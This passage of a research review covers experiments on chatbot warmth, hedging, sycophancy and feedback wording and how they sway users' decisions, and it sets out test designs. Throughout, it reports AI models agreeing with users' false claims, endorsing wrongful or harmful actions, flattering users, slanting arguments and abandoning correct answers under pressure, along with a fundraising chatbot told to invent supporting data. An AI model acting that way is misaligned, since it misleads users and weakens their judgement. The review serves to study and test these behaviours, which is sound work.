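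Even that conclusion is tentative. The paper reports five overlapping analyses of how warmth affected agreement and accuracy, so under the Holm correction the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.01 to be significant. Across all six questions, the effect on agreement was not significant (p = 0.077).

Warmth also had no detectable effect on how many questions people got right. Part of the reason may be that people agreed more with the chatbot's right answers as well as its wrong ones, so the two effects offset each other. Each question also had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

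Participants could check facts elsewhere, but how often they did so varied widely. Eighty-two visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check elsewhere, but the chatbot's warmth made no detectable difference to checking.

When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven people mentioned its manner, and four of those saw it as a drawback. Yazan and colleagues infer that warmth works subconsciously. That is possible, but people may have noticed the warmth and left it out of a short written answer.

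People rated the neutral chatbot's warmth at 4.78 out of 7, compared with 5.66 for the warm one. The experiment therefore measured the effect of making a fairly warm chatbot warmer. Comparing the warm chatbot with an impersonal one might show a larger difference.

### A gloomy fundraiser

The mismatch between ratings and decisions was clearest in an experiment by Genç and colleagues. In it, 360 people chatted for three minutes with a chatbot that was raising money for a fictional wildlife charity, then said how much of a virtual €10 they would give. Each person used one of eight chatbots, whose expressed personalities combined an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive manner, and emotional or rational reasoning.

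People rated the pessimistic chatbots as less competent and slightly less trustworthy than the optimistic ones, and felt worse after talking to them. But donations didn't differ significantly across the eight chatbots (p = 0.07), and the pessimistic ones tended to raise slightly more (p = 0.05). That difference accounted for about 1% of the variation in donations.

Yet people who trusted their chatbot more gave more, with donations €0.97 higher for each extra point of trust and €0.92 higher for each extra point of perceived competence. The voice that lowered trust still raised at least as much money, so a company that saw only these correlations could wrongly expect a more trusted voice to raise more. People who already want to give may rate a fundraiser more kindly, which would produce the correlation even if trust caused no donations.

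Genç and colleagues warn that chatbots could use pessimistic language to put people in a bad mood and so make them comply. The effect on mood was clear, but the effect on donations was too small and uncertain to support the claim about compliance. The money was also virtual, so donating cost people nothing.

The chatbots' instructions covered content as well as tone, so the experiment didn't isolate tone. The pessimistic ones had to dwell on loss and death and never mention hope, while the optimistic ones told success stories. The rational ones used statistics, and all eight could invent supporting data. If donations had differed clearly, the arguments would have been as good an explanation as the personality.

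Tone also had no detectable effect on people's choices in Okoso and colleagues' film and reoffending tasks, nor did a warmer style in Cheng and colleagues' work on personal conflicts. None of these results rules out a small effect of tone on decisions, but they make a large and general one unlikely.

### When a new tone changes the content

Even a careful rewrite can alter what a text claims. Okoso and colleagues meant to change only the tone of their texts, but the neutral version said that cancelling student debt "can reduce" financial stress, while the authoritative version said that it "will decisively reduce" it. For one defendant, a drink-driving offence raised the risk of reoffending "slightly" in the neutral text and "moderately" in the formal one. A reader who finds the authoritative version more convincing may be responding to its stronger claim.

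The problem can be greater when developers train a model to adopt a tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style while preserving the meaning and the facts. They then used the new replies to fine-tune five models, that is, to train them further on a fairly small set of examples. The models ranged from Llama-8b, small enough to run on a good home computer, to GPT-4o.

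Ibrahim and colleagues tested each model before and after on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. They also added personal remarks or mistaken beliefs to the questions. On average, the warm models gave more wrong answers than the originals in every case:

| What the user's message contained | Extra wrong answers from the warm models |
|---|---|
| A question only | 7.4 percentage points |
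| A question and admiration for the model | 5.2 points |
| A question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| A question and a mistaken belief | 11 points |
| A question, a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

In one example, a user who is feeling down says that the Earth is flat. The original model gently corrects the mistake, but the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees.

The paper's headline figure is a rise in error rates of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average increases were mostly smaller. On plain questions, they ranged from 4.9 points for trivia to 8.6 for medicine. A fairer summary of the typical increase is 7 to 12 points, which is still large for models that originally got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task.

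Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models learned the pattern from people, who often soften or avoid hard truths to stay on good terms. Training a model to sound like a caring friend may also make it as reluctant to contradict someone as a friend would be. Another possibility is that the people who rate models' answers during earlier training reward warmth even when the answer is wrong.

Several checks suggest that warmth caused the increase in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. They wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Most importantly, when Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned the three largest models on the same conversations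 rewritten in a cold style, error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below.

Instructing models to be warm, without retraining them, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects. In the worst cases, when users stated a mistaken belief, the instruction lowered one model's accuracy by 14 points and another's by 12.

The paper first appeared in July 2025 as *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). The published version adds GPT-4o to the cold comparison. Its average increase in errors on plain questions is unchanged, but its title says that warmth "can" reduce accuracy.

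Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (October 2026) blamed the training data rather than warmth in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They built a similar set of conversations, about ten times as large, and fine-tuned three small models on it. One version of the data had warm replies and another kept ChatGPT's original replies. If warmth were the cause, training on the original replies should have done little harm.

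Training on the original replies did about as much harm as training on the warm ones, and often more. One model's score on a mathematics test fell from 39% to 25% after training on the original replies, but rose to 41% after training on the warm ones. On trivia, the warm versions of two models scored 4 points lower than the versions trained on the original replies, while the warm version of the third scored 9 points higher. Shi and colleagues argue that training on long chats makes a model worse at short factual questions because the two are so different.

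That explanation doesn't fit easily with the cold models, which were trained on the same conversations as the warm ones and mostly stayed accurate. Model size may account for some of the difference, because Shi and colleagues trained models about the size of Llama-8b, the only one of Ibrahim and colleagues' models to lose general knowledge. The comparison texts also differ, because a language model rewrote the cold replies, whereas the original replies came from ChatGPT some years ago and may have been lower in quality.

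Shi and colleagues' second experiment gives less support to the claim in their title. They fine-tuned the same models on a smaller set of examples that resembled the test questions. Warm training then changed mathematics and trivia scores by at most 4 points, but honesty scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points in the three models. The honesty test checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as true. Models trained to be warm only with users who needed emotional support, and direct, firm or professional otherwise, scored higher on honesty in every case.

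Together, the papers suggest that warmth training probably does cause errors in larger models. In small models, fine-tuning alone can do so much damage that it is hard to tell how much warmth adds. All the models are at least a year old, and companies that train for warmth and accuracy together may avoid the problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a November 2026 paper that re-examines sycophancy more broadly, attributes the pressure towards sycophancy in training to the rules for scoring a model's replies, which developers can rewrite.

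For someone testing a product, knowing that retraining a chatbot could lead to more wrong answers matters more than knowing why. None of these tests of models included people making decisions. But if a retrained chatbot gives more wrong answers, people who rely on it as much as before will make worse decisions.

### Confident and hedged answers

A model is well calibrated if it sounds as sure as it is accurate. Of the answers it presents as 90% certain, about 90% should be right. The mismatch is easy to calculate:

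calibration gap = stated confidence − share of answers that are right

If a model gives 200 answers with a stated confidence of 90% each, and 140 are right, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 20 points (90% − 70%). Most answers don't include a percentage, so researchers can ask readers how likely each answer is to be right. The average of these estimates measures how sure the model sounds to them.

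In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy.

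The best-known experiment on hedging is *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* by Kim and colleagues (2024), in which 404 people answered medical questions. When the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as the one in the title, people agreed with the AI less often and got more questions right. An impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Even with hedging, the AI didn't help overall. According to Yazan and colleagues, people with access to it checked other sources less and did worse than people without it.

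A hedge doesn't help everywhere, because it also puts people off right answers. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. People follow 90% of its confident answers and 50% of its hedged ones, whether or not the answers are right, and choose the opposite answer otherwise. The result then depends on where the model hedges:

| Where the model hedges | Questions people get right |
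|---|---|
| Nowhere | 74 |
| On all 100 answers | 50 |
| On 20 answers at random (4 of them wrong) | About 69 |
| On 20 doubtful answers (12 of them wrong) | About 76 |

The general rule for this example is:

change in people's right answers = drop in agreement × (wrong answers hedged − right answers hedged)

If a hedge just makes people less likely to agree with an answer, hedging therefore helps only when more than half of the hedged answers are wrong. If it also leads people to check the answer, hedging can help even when most of the hedged answers are right. A disclaimer under every answer doesn't show people which ones to check, and if they learn to ignore it, it won't make them less likely to agree or more likely to check.

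Two more recent experiments varied how confident the wording was and found no clear effect on decisions, but neither isolated the effect of confidence. Okoso and colleagues found no significant difference between authoritative and neutral tones in any of their three tasks, but in the example about student debt, the authoritative version also made a stronger claim.

Genç and colleagues told their submissive chatbots to use words such as "perhaps" and "maybe", and their authoritative ones to avoid them. Donations were about the same for both. A word count of test conversations showed no significant difference in how much certainty the two kinds expressed. When a separate group of 193 people tried to identify the personalities, only about a quarter of those who met an optimistic, submissive chatbot recognised it as submissive. Donations may therefore have been similar because the hedges were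 missing or because a cheerful tone made them hard to notice.

### Emphasis in a spoken choice

Speech adds cues that writing lacks, such as pace and stress. In *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation*, Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a voice assistant asks for permission to use someone's data. They ran two studies, with 343 and 594 people, and planned both analyses in advance.

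In one comparison, Leschanowsky and colleagues changed how fast the voice said "Accept" and "Decline". Slowing down a word can emphasise it. The changes shifted people's decisions towards accepting, though the effect was less controllable than the researchers had predicted. This is a cleaner test of tone than most written ones, because the words are the same at either speed.

The researchers changed the pace deliberately, to see whether a voice could mislead people. But speech software has to set the length of every word, so it could stress one option without anyone intending it. A team that reviews only a voice assistant's script would miss this nudge.

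People were also less likely to accept a spoken request than a written one. Leschanowsky and colleagues link this to the mental effort of following a request by ear. A company that moves a chatbot from text to voice may therefore change users' decisions even if the wording stays the same.

### How to test a single cue

The main weakness of these experiments is that several things changed at once. Yazan and colleagues' warm answers, for example, had praise, emojis, emotional words and a longer text, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. A better test has the following steps:

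1. Choose one cue, such as a friendly opening line, and leave everything else alone.
2. Write a right and a wrong answer to each question in a neutral tone, with the same structure and length. If the question has no right answer, write one recommendation for each option.
3. Add the cue by editing the neutral text. Asking a model for a new friendly answer may produce new facts. If the greeting adds eight words, add a bland sentence of about eight words to the neutral version.
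4. Ask people who don't know the purpose of the test to compare the claims in the two versions, including how certain each one sounds. Reject any pair in which "can" has become "will".
5. Ask a separate group whether they notice the cue.
6. Run the randomised before-and-after test, and record people's opinion of the system as well as their decisions.
7. Report the effect on agreement separately for right and wrong advice. To claim that the cue does more harm than good, or works better on one kind of advice, test the difference between the two effects directly.

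Fixed answers can show what a cue does to people, but not what it does to the model. The tester also has to put the same questions to the real system in its old and new voices and count the errors. Some of the messages should express sadness or a mistaken belief, since the warm models did worst there and standard tests would have missed it. The two results combine as follows:

share of answers that mislead people = share of answers that are wrong × overreliance

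Suppose a warmer voice raises the share of wrong answers from 12% to 19%, and overreliance (the share of wrong answers that people accept) from 40% to 45%. The share of all answers that mislead people then rises from 4.8% to about 8.6%. If the error rate had stayed at 12%, it would have risen only to 5.4%. Most of the harm in this example comes from the extra errors, which an experiment that used only fixed answers would not measure.

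## Testing agreement and praise

Testers have to look for sycophancy separately from warmth, because it affects what an answer contains as well as how it sounds, and an AI system can take a user's side in a flat tone. In experiments, making a chatbot more sycophantic moved people towards what they already favoured. The effect of ordinary chatbots, which are also somewhat sycophantic, is harder to establish. In the largest experiment on decisions, using an ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned opposite ways closer together.

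### Four forms of sycophancy

The nurse with the job offer could meet four kinds of sycophancy in one afternoon.

A chatbot can agree with a false claim. The nurse writes that forty extra minutes of travel, five days a week, adds up to only two hours. The chatbot replies, "Exactly, just two hours!", although the correct total is three hours and twenty minutes.

A chatbot can endorse a user's action. For example, a user mentions that she called in sick to attend an interview, which left two colleagues to run the ward, and the chatbot replies, "You had every right to put yourself first."

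An AI system can flatter a user even when its answer is entirely correct. For example, if she asks which hospital has the better pension scheme, the reply might begin, "What a sharp question! Few people plan this carefully."

A chatbot can also select arguments for the side a user already favours. If she says she is leaning towards accepting a job offer, it might list the higher pay and the permanent contract, whereas it would have listed the night shifts and the commute if she had been leaning towards declining. Both lists are accurate, so checking the facts would not reveal the slant.

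A system can show one form of sycophancy without the others. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who writes, "I think I did something wrong", and a chatbot that answers, "You did what's right for you". The reply contradicts the user's claim but endorses the action, so a test that counts only agreement with claims would miss the endorsement.

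In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the default, one told to put accuracy before agreement, and two told to be sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly. Both sycophantic versions validated users in 94% of replies. But when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the mild version ended up right on 45% of questions and the strong version on only 9%, compared with 60% for the default and 82% for the accuracy-first version. On a standard general knowledge test without that pressure, all four scored 53% or 54%.

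### How often models endorse what people did

Cheng and colleagues sent three sets of messages to 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. In the messages, people described things they had done or might do. The researchers measured the share of replies endorsing the action, among those that explicitly took a side.

| What the messages contained | Messages | Endorsed by models | Endorsed by people |
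|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 87% | 39% |
| Conflicts in which the writer was in the wrong, according to an online forum | 2,000 | 51% | 0% |
| Potentially harmful actions, such as lying or forging a signature | 6,560 | 47% | No comparison |

The paper's headline result is that AI models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The 49 seems to be the average difference in percentage points across the three sets (48, 51 and 47). It cannot be a relative increase, because none can be calculated for the forum conflicts, where the human rate is zero. On the requests for advice, the human rate is 39%. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives a rate for each model on these requests, ranging from 77% to 94% and averaging 87%. The models therefore endorsed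 the action 2.2 times as often as people did, a difference of about 48 percentage points. A relative increase of 49% would have put their rate at about 58%.

These percentages also leave out most of the replies, because between 57% and 86% of each model's replies to requests for advice took no explicit side, and neither did 68% of people's. As a share of all replies, explicit endorsement ranged from 11% to 40% across the models, compared with 12% for people. The clearest difference between the models and people was in explicit disapproval, which people expressed in 19% of their replies and no model expressed in more than about 7%.

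The 51% for conflicts also needs careful interpretation. The researchers took posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and kept only those where the forum had blamed the writer. Any disagreement with the forum therefore counts as sycophancy, even if the model was simply mistaken or had a reasonable case. Describing the same conflict from both sides avoids this problem.

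### Endorsement in personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts from the forum. In one conflict, a man told relatives at Christmas that his wife was pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants then read a reply saying they were either in the wrong or not in the wrong. In the other experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot that either endorsed or condemned what they had done.

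Afterwards, participants used seven-point scales to rate how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how many points higher or lower the ratings were after endorsement than after criticism.

| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
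| Imagined conflict, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

In the imagined conflicts, participants also wrote a message to the other person. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of messages after reading criticism, but in 50% after reading endorsement. These messages are the experiments' closest measure of behaviour, though nobody sent them.

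A warm style made no detectable difference to either rating. Among people who read criticism, the data rule out an effect of warmth greater than about half a point, compared with a two-point difference between endorsement and criticism. Telling people that an AI had written the reply also made no detectable difference to these ratings. They trusted the same text less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them about as much. An "AI-generated" label is therefore unlikely to protect users from sycophancy.

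In the live chats, the researchers told one version of the AI to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They left out a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as approval. When the researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same conversations, both models endorsed users about as often as the endorsing version did, so only the endorsing version was realistic.

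The live experiment can't show that anyone reached a worse judgement. The researchers chose conflicts in which either side might have a point, so some participants who became surer that they were right may have been right.

One possible reason for the effect is that the endorsing chatbot rarely raised the other person's perspective. It did so in fewer than 10% of its replies, much less often than the condemning chatbot. Because the chatbots differed both in whether they endorsed the action and in which arguments they presented, the experiments can't separate the effects of the two.

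### Thirty economic and social decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether a chatbot pushes people further in the direction they already lean. About 1,500 US adults each completed ten of 30 tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, investing in a fund, estimating a tax bill or judging a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then chatted with an ordinary chatbot, a deliberately sycophantic one or neither, and made their decision. The tasks came from an earlier study, so the researchers could not choose ones that suited a particular result.

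About 62% of the arguments the ordinary chatbot raised supported the user's leaning. A given argument appeared in about 40% of chats when the user leaned towards the option it supported and in about 26% when the user leaned the other way, a difference of about 14 percentage points. The paper describes this difference as 29 points, but that figure adds together the shifts for arguments on each side.

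Yet chatting with the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between people who leaned opposite ways by 0.22 standard deviations, and the estimates showed a narrowing in 25 of the 30 tasks. The effect was not detectably different in tasks on moral questions or in tasks with a right answer. The ordinary chatbot also made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate in tasks with a right answer.

The deliberately sycophantic chatbot raised the share of supporting arguments to 77%, which removed most of the convergence.

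Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. About 82% predicted that an ordinary sycophantic chatbot would drive people apart, and only 10% predicted as much convergence as the experiment found. The effect used for this comparison was 0.134 standard deviations rather than 0.22, because Conlon and Schwardmann replaced people's choices in three yes-or-no tasks with how sure they were. The survey may have encouraged pessimistic forecasts, since its questions about sycophancy came before those about decisions.

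The result also doesn't seem to depend on the chatbot being unusually independent. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was more sycophantic than about three-quarters of the 102 other models they tested. All 102 gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average, but there has been no clear trend towards more sycophancy since 2024.

### Why biased advice can bring people together

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people learn something useful from the chatbot and allow for its bias. For example, suppose one person leans towards saving 20% of her income and another towards saving 10%, while the evidence points to 15%. The chatbot shifts its advice three points towards each user's leaning, so it recommends 18% to one and 12% to the other. If they expect this, they can correct for it:

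user's estimate = advice − bias the user expects

The first user subtracts three points and the second adds three, so both arrive at 15%. If the chatbot becomes more sycophantic and shifts its advice by five points, but users still correct for only three, they arrive at 17% and 13%. They are still closer together than when they started, but the extra sycophancy has made them converge less.

However, convergence alone doesn't show that people correct for sycophancy. If both users accepted the original advice without correcting for any bias, they would choose 18% and 12%, which are closer together than 20% and 10%.

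Conlon and Schwardmann have some further evidence for their explanation. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than people who used it less often (p = 0.02), perhaps because experience had taught them to discount its agreement. But frequent users may differ in other ways, such as how well they ask questions. The researchers also found no evidence that supportive arguments made opposing ones easier to accept.

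Of the three measures of sycophancy in the experiment, the share of supporting arguments best predicted how far people converged, and flattery was the weakest predictor. These are correlations, but they suggest that removing compliments such as "great question" from a chatbot's replies would do little to change its influence on users' decisions if it still made the same arguments.

### How both results can hold

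The experiments on personal conflicts and on economic decisions differ in several ways:

| | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A reply or chatbot that criticised the user | No chat |
| Subject | Conflicts with other people | Mostly economic decisions |
| Outcome | Beliefs and intentions | Decisions, most of them with real money at stake |

In both papers, a more sycophantic chatbot left people closer to their original side than a less sycophantic one did. The results seem to conflict only if readers mistake the difference between the effects of endorsement and condemnation for the effect of using AI at all.

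The subject of the conversation probably matters too. A chatbot that helps with a tax bill can supply a rule the user didn't know. In a quarrel, it usually has only the user's account of what happened, so it can add less. If chatbots bring people together by giving them useful information, as Conlon and Schwardmann argue, they should do so less in personal conflicts. People may also want to believe they treated a friend well, but few have such a stake in an estimate of a company's earnings.

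The outcomes are not equivalent either, since a person who tells a researcher she doesn't intend to apologise may still apologise the next morning.

Neither paper tested whether an ordinary chatbot makes people more stubborn in a personal conflict than they would have been without it, so this remains unclear. Conlon and Schwardmann's moral tasks come closest, but they involved sharing money with a stranger, which is not much like quarrelling with a sister. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could be more harmful where people's identity is involved, and they cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues on four polarised political issues. In that experiment, standard models had no effect on attitudes, but deliberately sycophantic ones sometimes did.

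### When agreement leaves a mistake in place

Agreement can also stop people from finding out that they are wrong. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) studied this by showing 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asking them to work out the rule. Most people first think of something like "even numbers that go up by two" in such puzzles, but the actual rule was that all three numbers were even. Participants made three guesses, and a chatbot gave another example after each one.

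If the chatbot responds to "even numbers that go up by two" with 8, 10, 12, the example fits both the guess and the real rule, so it does nothing to correct the mistake. It can even make a perfectly rational person more confident:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the example under her rule ÷ chance of the example under the real rule)

The chatbot chose 8, 10, 12 because it fitted her guess, so the example is not evidence for that guess. But it would look like strong evidence if she thought the chatbot had picked at random from the sequences that fit the rule. Suppose the puzzle uses even numbers from 2 to 20, and numbers can repeat. Eight sequences fit her rule and 1,000 fit the real one, so a random pick would produce 8, 10, 12 with a chance of 1 in 8 under her rule and 1 in 1,000 under the real one. On that assumption, she should multiply her odds in favour of her rule over the real one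 by 125.

Participants' results depended heavily on how the chatbot chose its examples:

| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the default chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses, but still became more confident. In a fifth group, whose chatbot was instructed to praise people's thinking but not told which examples to choose, 11.8% found the rule. Flattery was evidently not the main obstacle, since people did no better with the default chatbot, which had no instructions to praise them.

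Batista and Griffiths note that the default chatbot may have treated a guess as a request for examples that fit it, rather than trying to please the user. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it shows that random examples helped people more than the default ones did, but not that the default chatbot made them worse at the puzzle. More people dropped out of the random group, which could also have affected the comparison. About 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group whose examples fitted their guesses.

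In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students new to machine learning to fix two faulty programs, one with a sycophantic chatbot that validated their mistaken ideas and one with a chatbot that corrected them. With the correcting chatbot, the students closed 49% of the gap between the faulty program's score and that of a fully repaired one. With the sycophantic chatbot, they closed only 5%, which was not significantly better than no improvement. They also over-relied on the sycophantic chatbot much more often.

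The difference is large, but the group was small and individual results varied widely. The correcting chatbot also had help from another model, which compared each student message with the solutions before the chatbot replied and passed on any misconceptions it found. An ordinary chatbot would have to detect those mistakes itself.

In pilot sessions run by Bo and colleagues, the two chatbots behaved much alike when students asked an open question such as "tell me what's wrong with the code", because the students had revealed little about what they believed. Users may therefore get more independent advice if they ask before giving their own view. Neutral questions can also make a sycophantic system look unbiased in tests.

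### Whether users prefer agreement

Together, the experiments suggest that people often give lower ratings to a chatbot that challenges them, but don't seem to want more agreement than ordinary chatbots already provide. This is a narrower conclusion than the one Cheng and colleagues draw, which is that people prefer sycophantic AI.

| Study | Comparison | What users preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Endorsing or condemning | Endorsing |
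| Naveed and Fain | Default or accuracy-first | Default |
| Naveed and Fain | Default or extra sycophancy | No detectable difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary or extra sycophancy | Ordinary, by a small margin |
| Bo and colleagues | Validating or correcting mistakes | No detectable difference |

In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, people rated the endorsing chatbot 8 to 9% higher on trust and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Their stated likelihood of using it again, taken after a single chat, is weak evidence for the claim in the paper's title that sycophantic AI "promotes dependence".

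Naveed and Fain had 200 people each discuss political questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of their four versions. On five-point scales, people rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points lower than the default for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default. Participants changed their opinion ratings in 36 to 39% of discussions, whichever version they used. In a separate experiment, 198 people used the same versions to improve emails, and the quality of the final emails didn't detectably differ between versions.

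Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra sycophancy slightly less useful and enjoyable, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot for a later task, though this difference could easily be due to chance. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have found the level of agreement that users like best.

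People may object more to how they are corrected than to being corrected. Naveed and Fain changed both how often the chatbot was instructed to disagree and how it expressed disagreement, so they can't tell which change lowered the ratings. Bo and colleagues' correcting chatbot might begin with "Great idea" before explaining the mistake, and students rated it about the same as the sycophantic one. The experiment had only 24 students, so it could have missed a moderate preference, but it suggests that a chatbot can contradict people without making them dislike it. A 2×2 experiment that varied disagreement and politeness separately could test this.

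Preferences also vary with the situation. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) studied 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments, mostly about ChatGPT. Many users found constant praise irritating, and some worried that the chatbot never challenged bad ideas. Others, including people coping with trauma or isolation, wanted affirmation. People who post about sycophancy are not typical users, so these accounts show that both preferences exist but not how common they are.

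Satisfaction ratings are a poor test for sycophancy. Users can rate a chatbot lower for correcting them, and their ratings may not reveal that it has stopped doing so. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, 71% of the students noticed no difference between two chatbots, although one had helped them far more. Developers who train models on users' approval face the same problem.

### How to test a system from both sides

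Some of the Reddit users devised their own tests. They presented an idea they knew to be weak, or pretended to be someone else and asked again. A more systematic version puts the same case to the system from both sides:

1. Write at least three versions of each decision: one in which the user leans towards an option, one in which she leans away from it, and one in which she gives no leaning. Keep every other fact the same.
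2. Before running the test, list the main points for and against the option. Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 for their 30 tasks.
3. Start a new conversation for each version, with any memory of earlier chats turned off. Repeat each one several times, since the replies will vary.
4. Ask raters who can't see the user's message to mark which points each reply mentions. Specific points are easier to judge than general approval. When two people sorted replies for Cheng and colleagues into explicit endorsement, implicit endorsement, disapproval and neutral, they agreed only 49% of the time.
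5. Calculate how much the user's leaning changes the choice of points:

slant = share of points mentioned when the user leans towards them − share mentioned when the user leans away

Suppose there are four reasons to accept a job and four to decline it. When the user leans towards accepting, the chatbot mentions all four reasons to accept and one to decline. When she leans towards declining, it mentions two reasons to accept and three to decline. The slant is 50 percentage points for the reasons to accept (4/4 − 2/4) and 50 for the reasons to decline (3/4 − 1/4). Conlon and Schwardmann's data imply an average slant of about 12 percentage points in the ordinary chatbot's first replies and 33 in those of the deliberately sycophantic one.

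Counting points in only one version can mislead. If a job is attractive, a chatbot might mention three points in favour and one against, whichever way the user leans. For a user who leans towards accepting, 75% of the points are supportive, but the slant is zero. The version in which the user expresses no leaning shows which option the system tends to favour by itself.

For a personal conflict, describe the same events once from each person's point of view and ask who was in the wrong. Then calculate:

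both-sides rate = conflicts in which the system clears both people ÷ all conflicts tested

Naveed and Fain tried this with 1,591 conflicts. The default version cleared both people in 25% of them, the accuracy-first version in 19%, the mildly sycophantic version in 41% and the strongly sycophantic version in 63%. The ideal rate is not necessarily zero, because sometimes nobody is to blame. Testers should also count how often the system blames both people, because a chatbot that blamed everyone would never clear both people, but its advice would be no more useful. A rate of 25% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points with 100 conflicts and about 4 with 400.

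Evaluators can test for agreement with false claims by asking questions with known answers, objecting to the system's correct answers without giving a reason, and counting how often it abandons them. They can then correct some of its wrong answers with good evidence, because a system that never changes its answers would pass the first half of the test.

To find out how a chatbot's slant towards agreement and praise affects people's decisions in personal conflicts, testers could give one group an ordinary chatbot and another group none. A few weeks later, they could ask both groups whether they had apologised.

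## Testing feedback on performance and habits

Feedback can nudge people because it often comes just before another choice. A student who scores 14 out of 20 can practise more, start the next topic or close the app, and the wording of the result may affect which she does. The same goes for comments on a draft, reminders to exercise and a voice assistant's remark about a dinner order. Recent experiments show that wording affects how people feel about feedback and what they say they will do. Few have measured actual behaviour, and their results are mixed.

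### How wording could change the next choice

Praise can credit a student's ability ("You're a natural") or what she did ("Checking each step paid off"). *Improving Automated Feedback Systems for Tutor Training in Low-Resource Scenarios* (2025) advises tutors to avoid praise that attributes success to "innate qualities beyond the student's control". A student can repeat a strategy that worked. But if she thinks she succeeded because of talent, a later failure may suggest that she lacks it, and she has less reason to keep trying.

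The evidence on praise is mixed. *The Future of Feedback* (Meyer, Köller and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 50 scholars discussed the research. Praise can raise motivation when it recognises effort, strategy or progress, but it can reduce engagement when it implies that the goal has been reached. Some studies have linked praise to less effort and worse performance. Learners might also find praise from an AI less authentic, which could weaken its effect.

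Developers may not have chosen the praise. *Evaluation of Large Language Models' educational feedback in Higher Education* (2026) found general praise in all 35 pieces of feedback it analysed, across every model tested. The feedback differed more between models in how well it acknowledged progress, which requires some knowledge of the student's earlier work.

People who see how they compare with others can try to catch up, decide that they never will, or conclude that they have already done enough. *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (2026) describes a programme that showed tutors and learners each side's share of the talking, next to the group average. The feedback to tutors did not change the balance of talk, so seeing an average does not necessarily move people towards it.

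Reminders can use gain wording ("A walk today will help you sleep") or loss wording ("Skip your walk and you'll sleep worse"). According to *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), earlier research has consistently found that gain wording helps promote physical activity, while results for loss wording vary. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) makes a weaker claim, reporting favourable effects of gain wording in "several studies". A message that motivates one person may discourage another.

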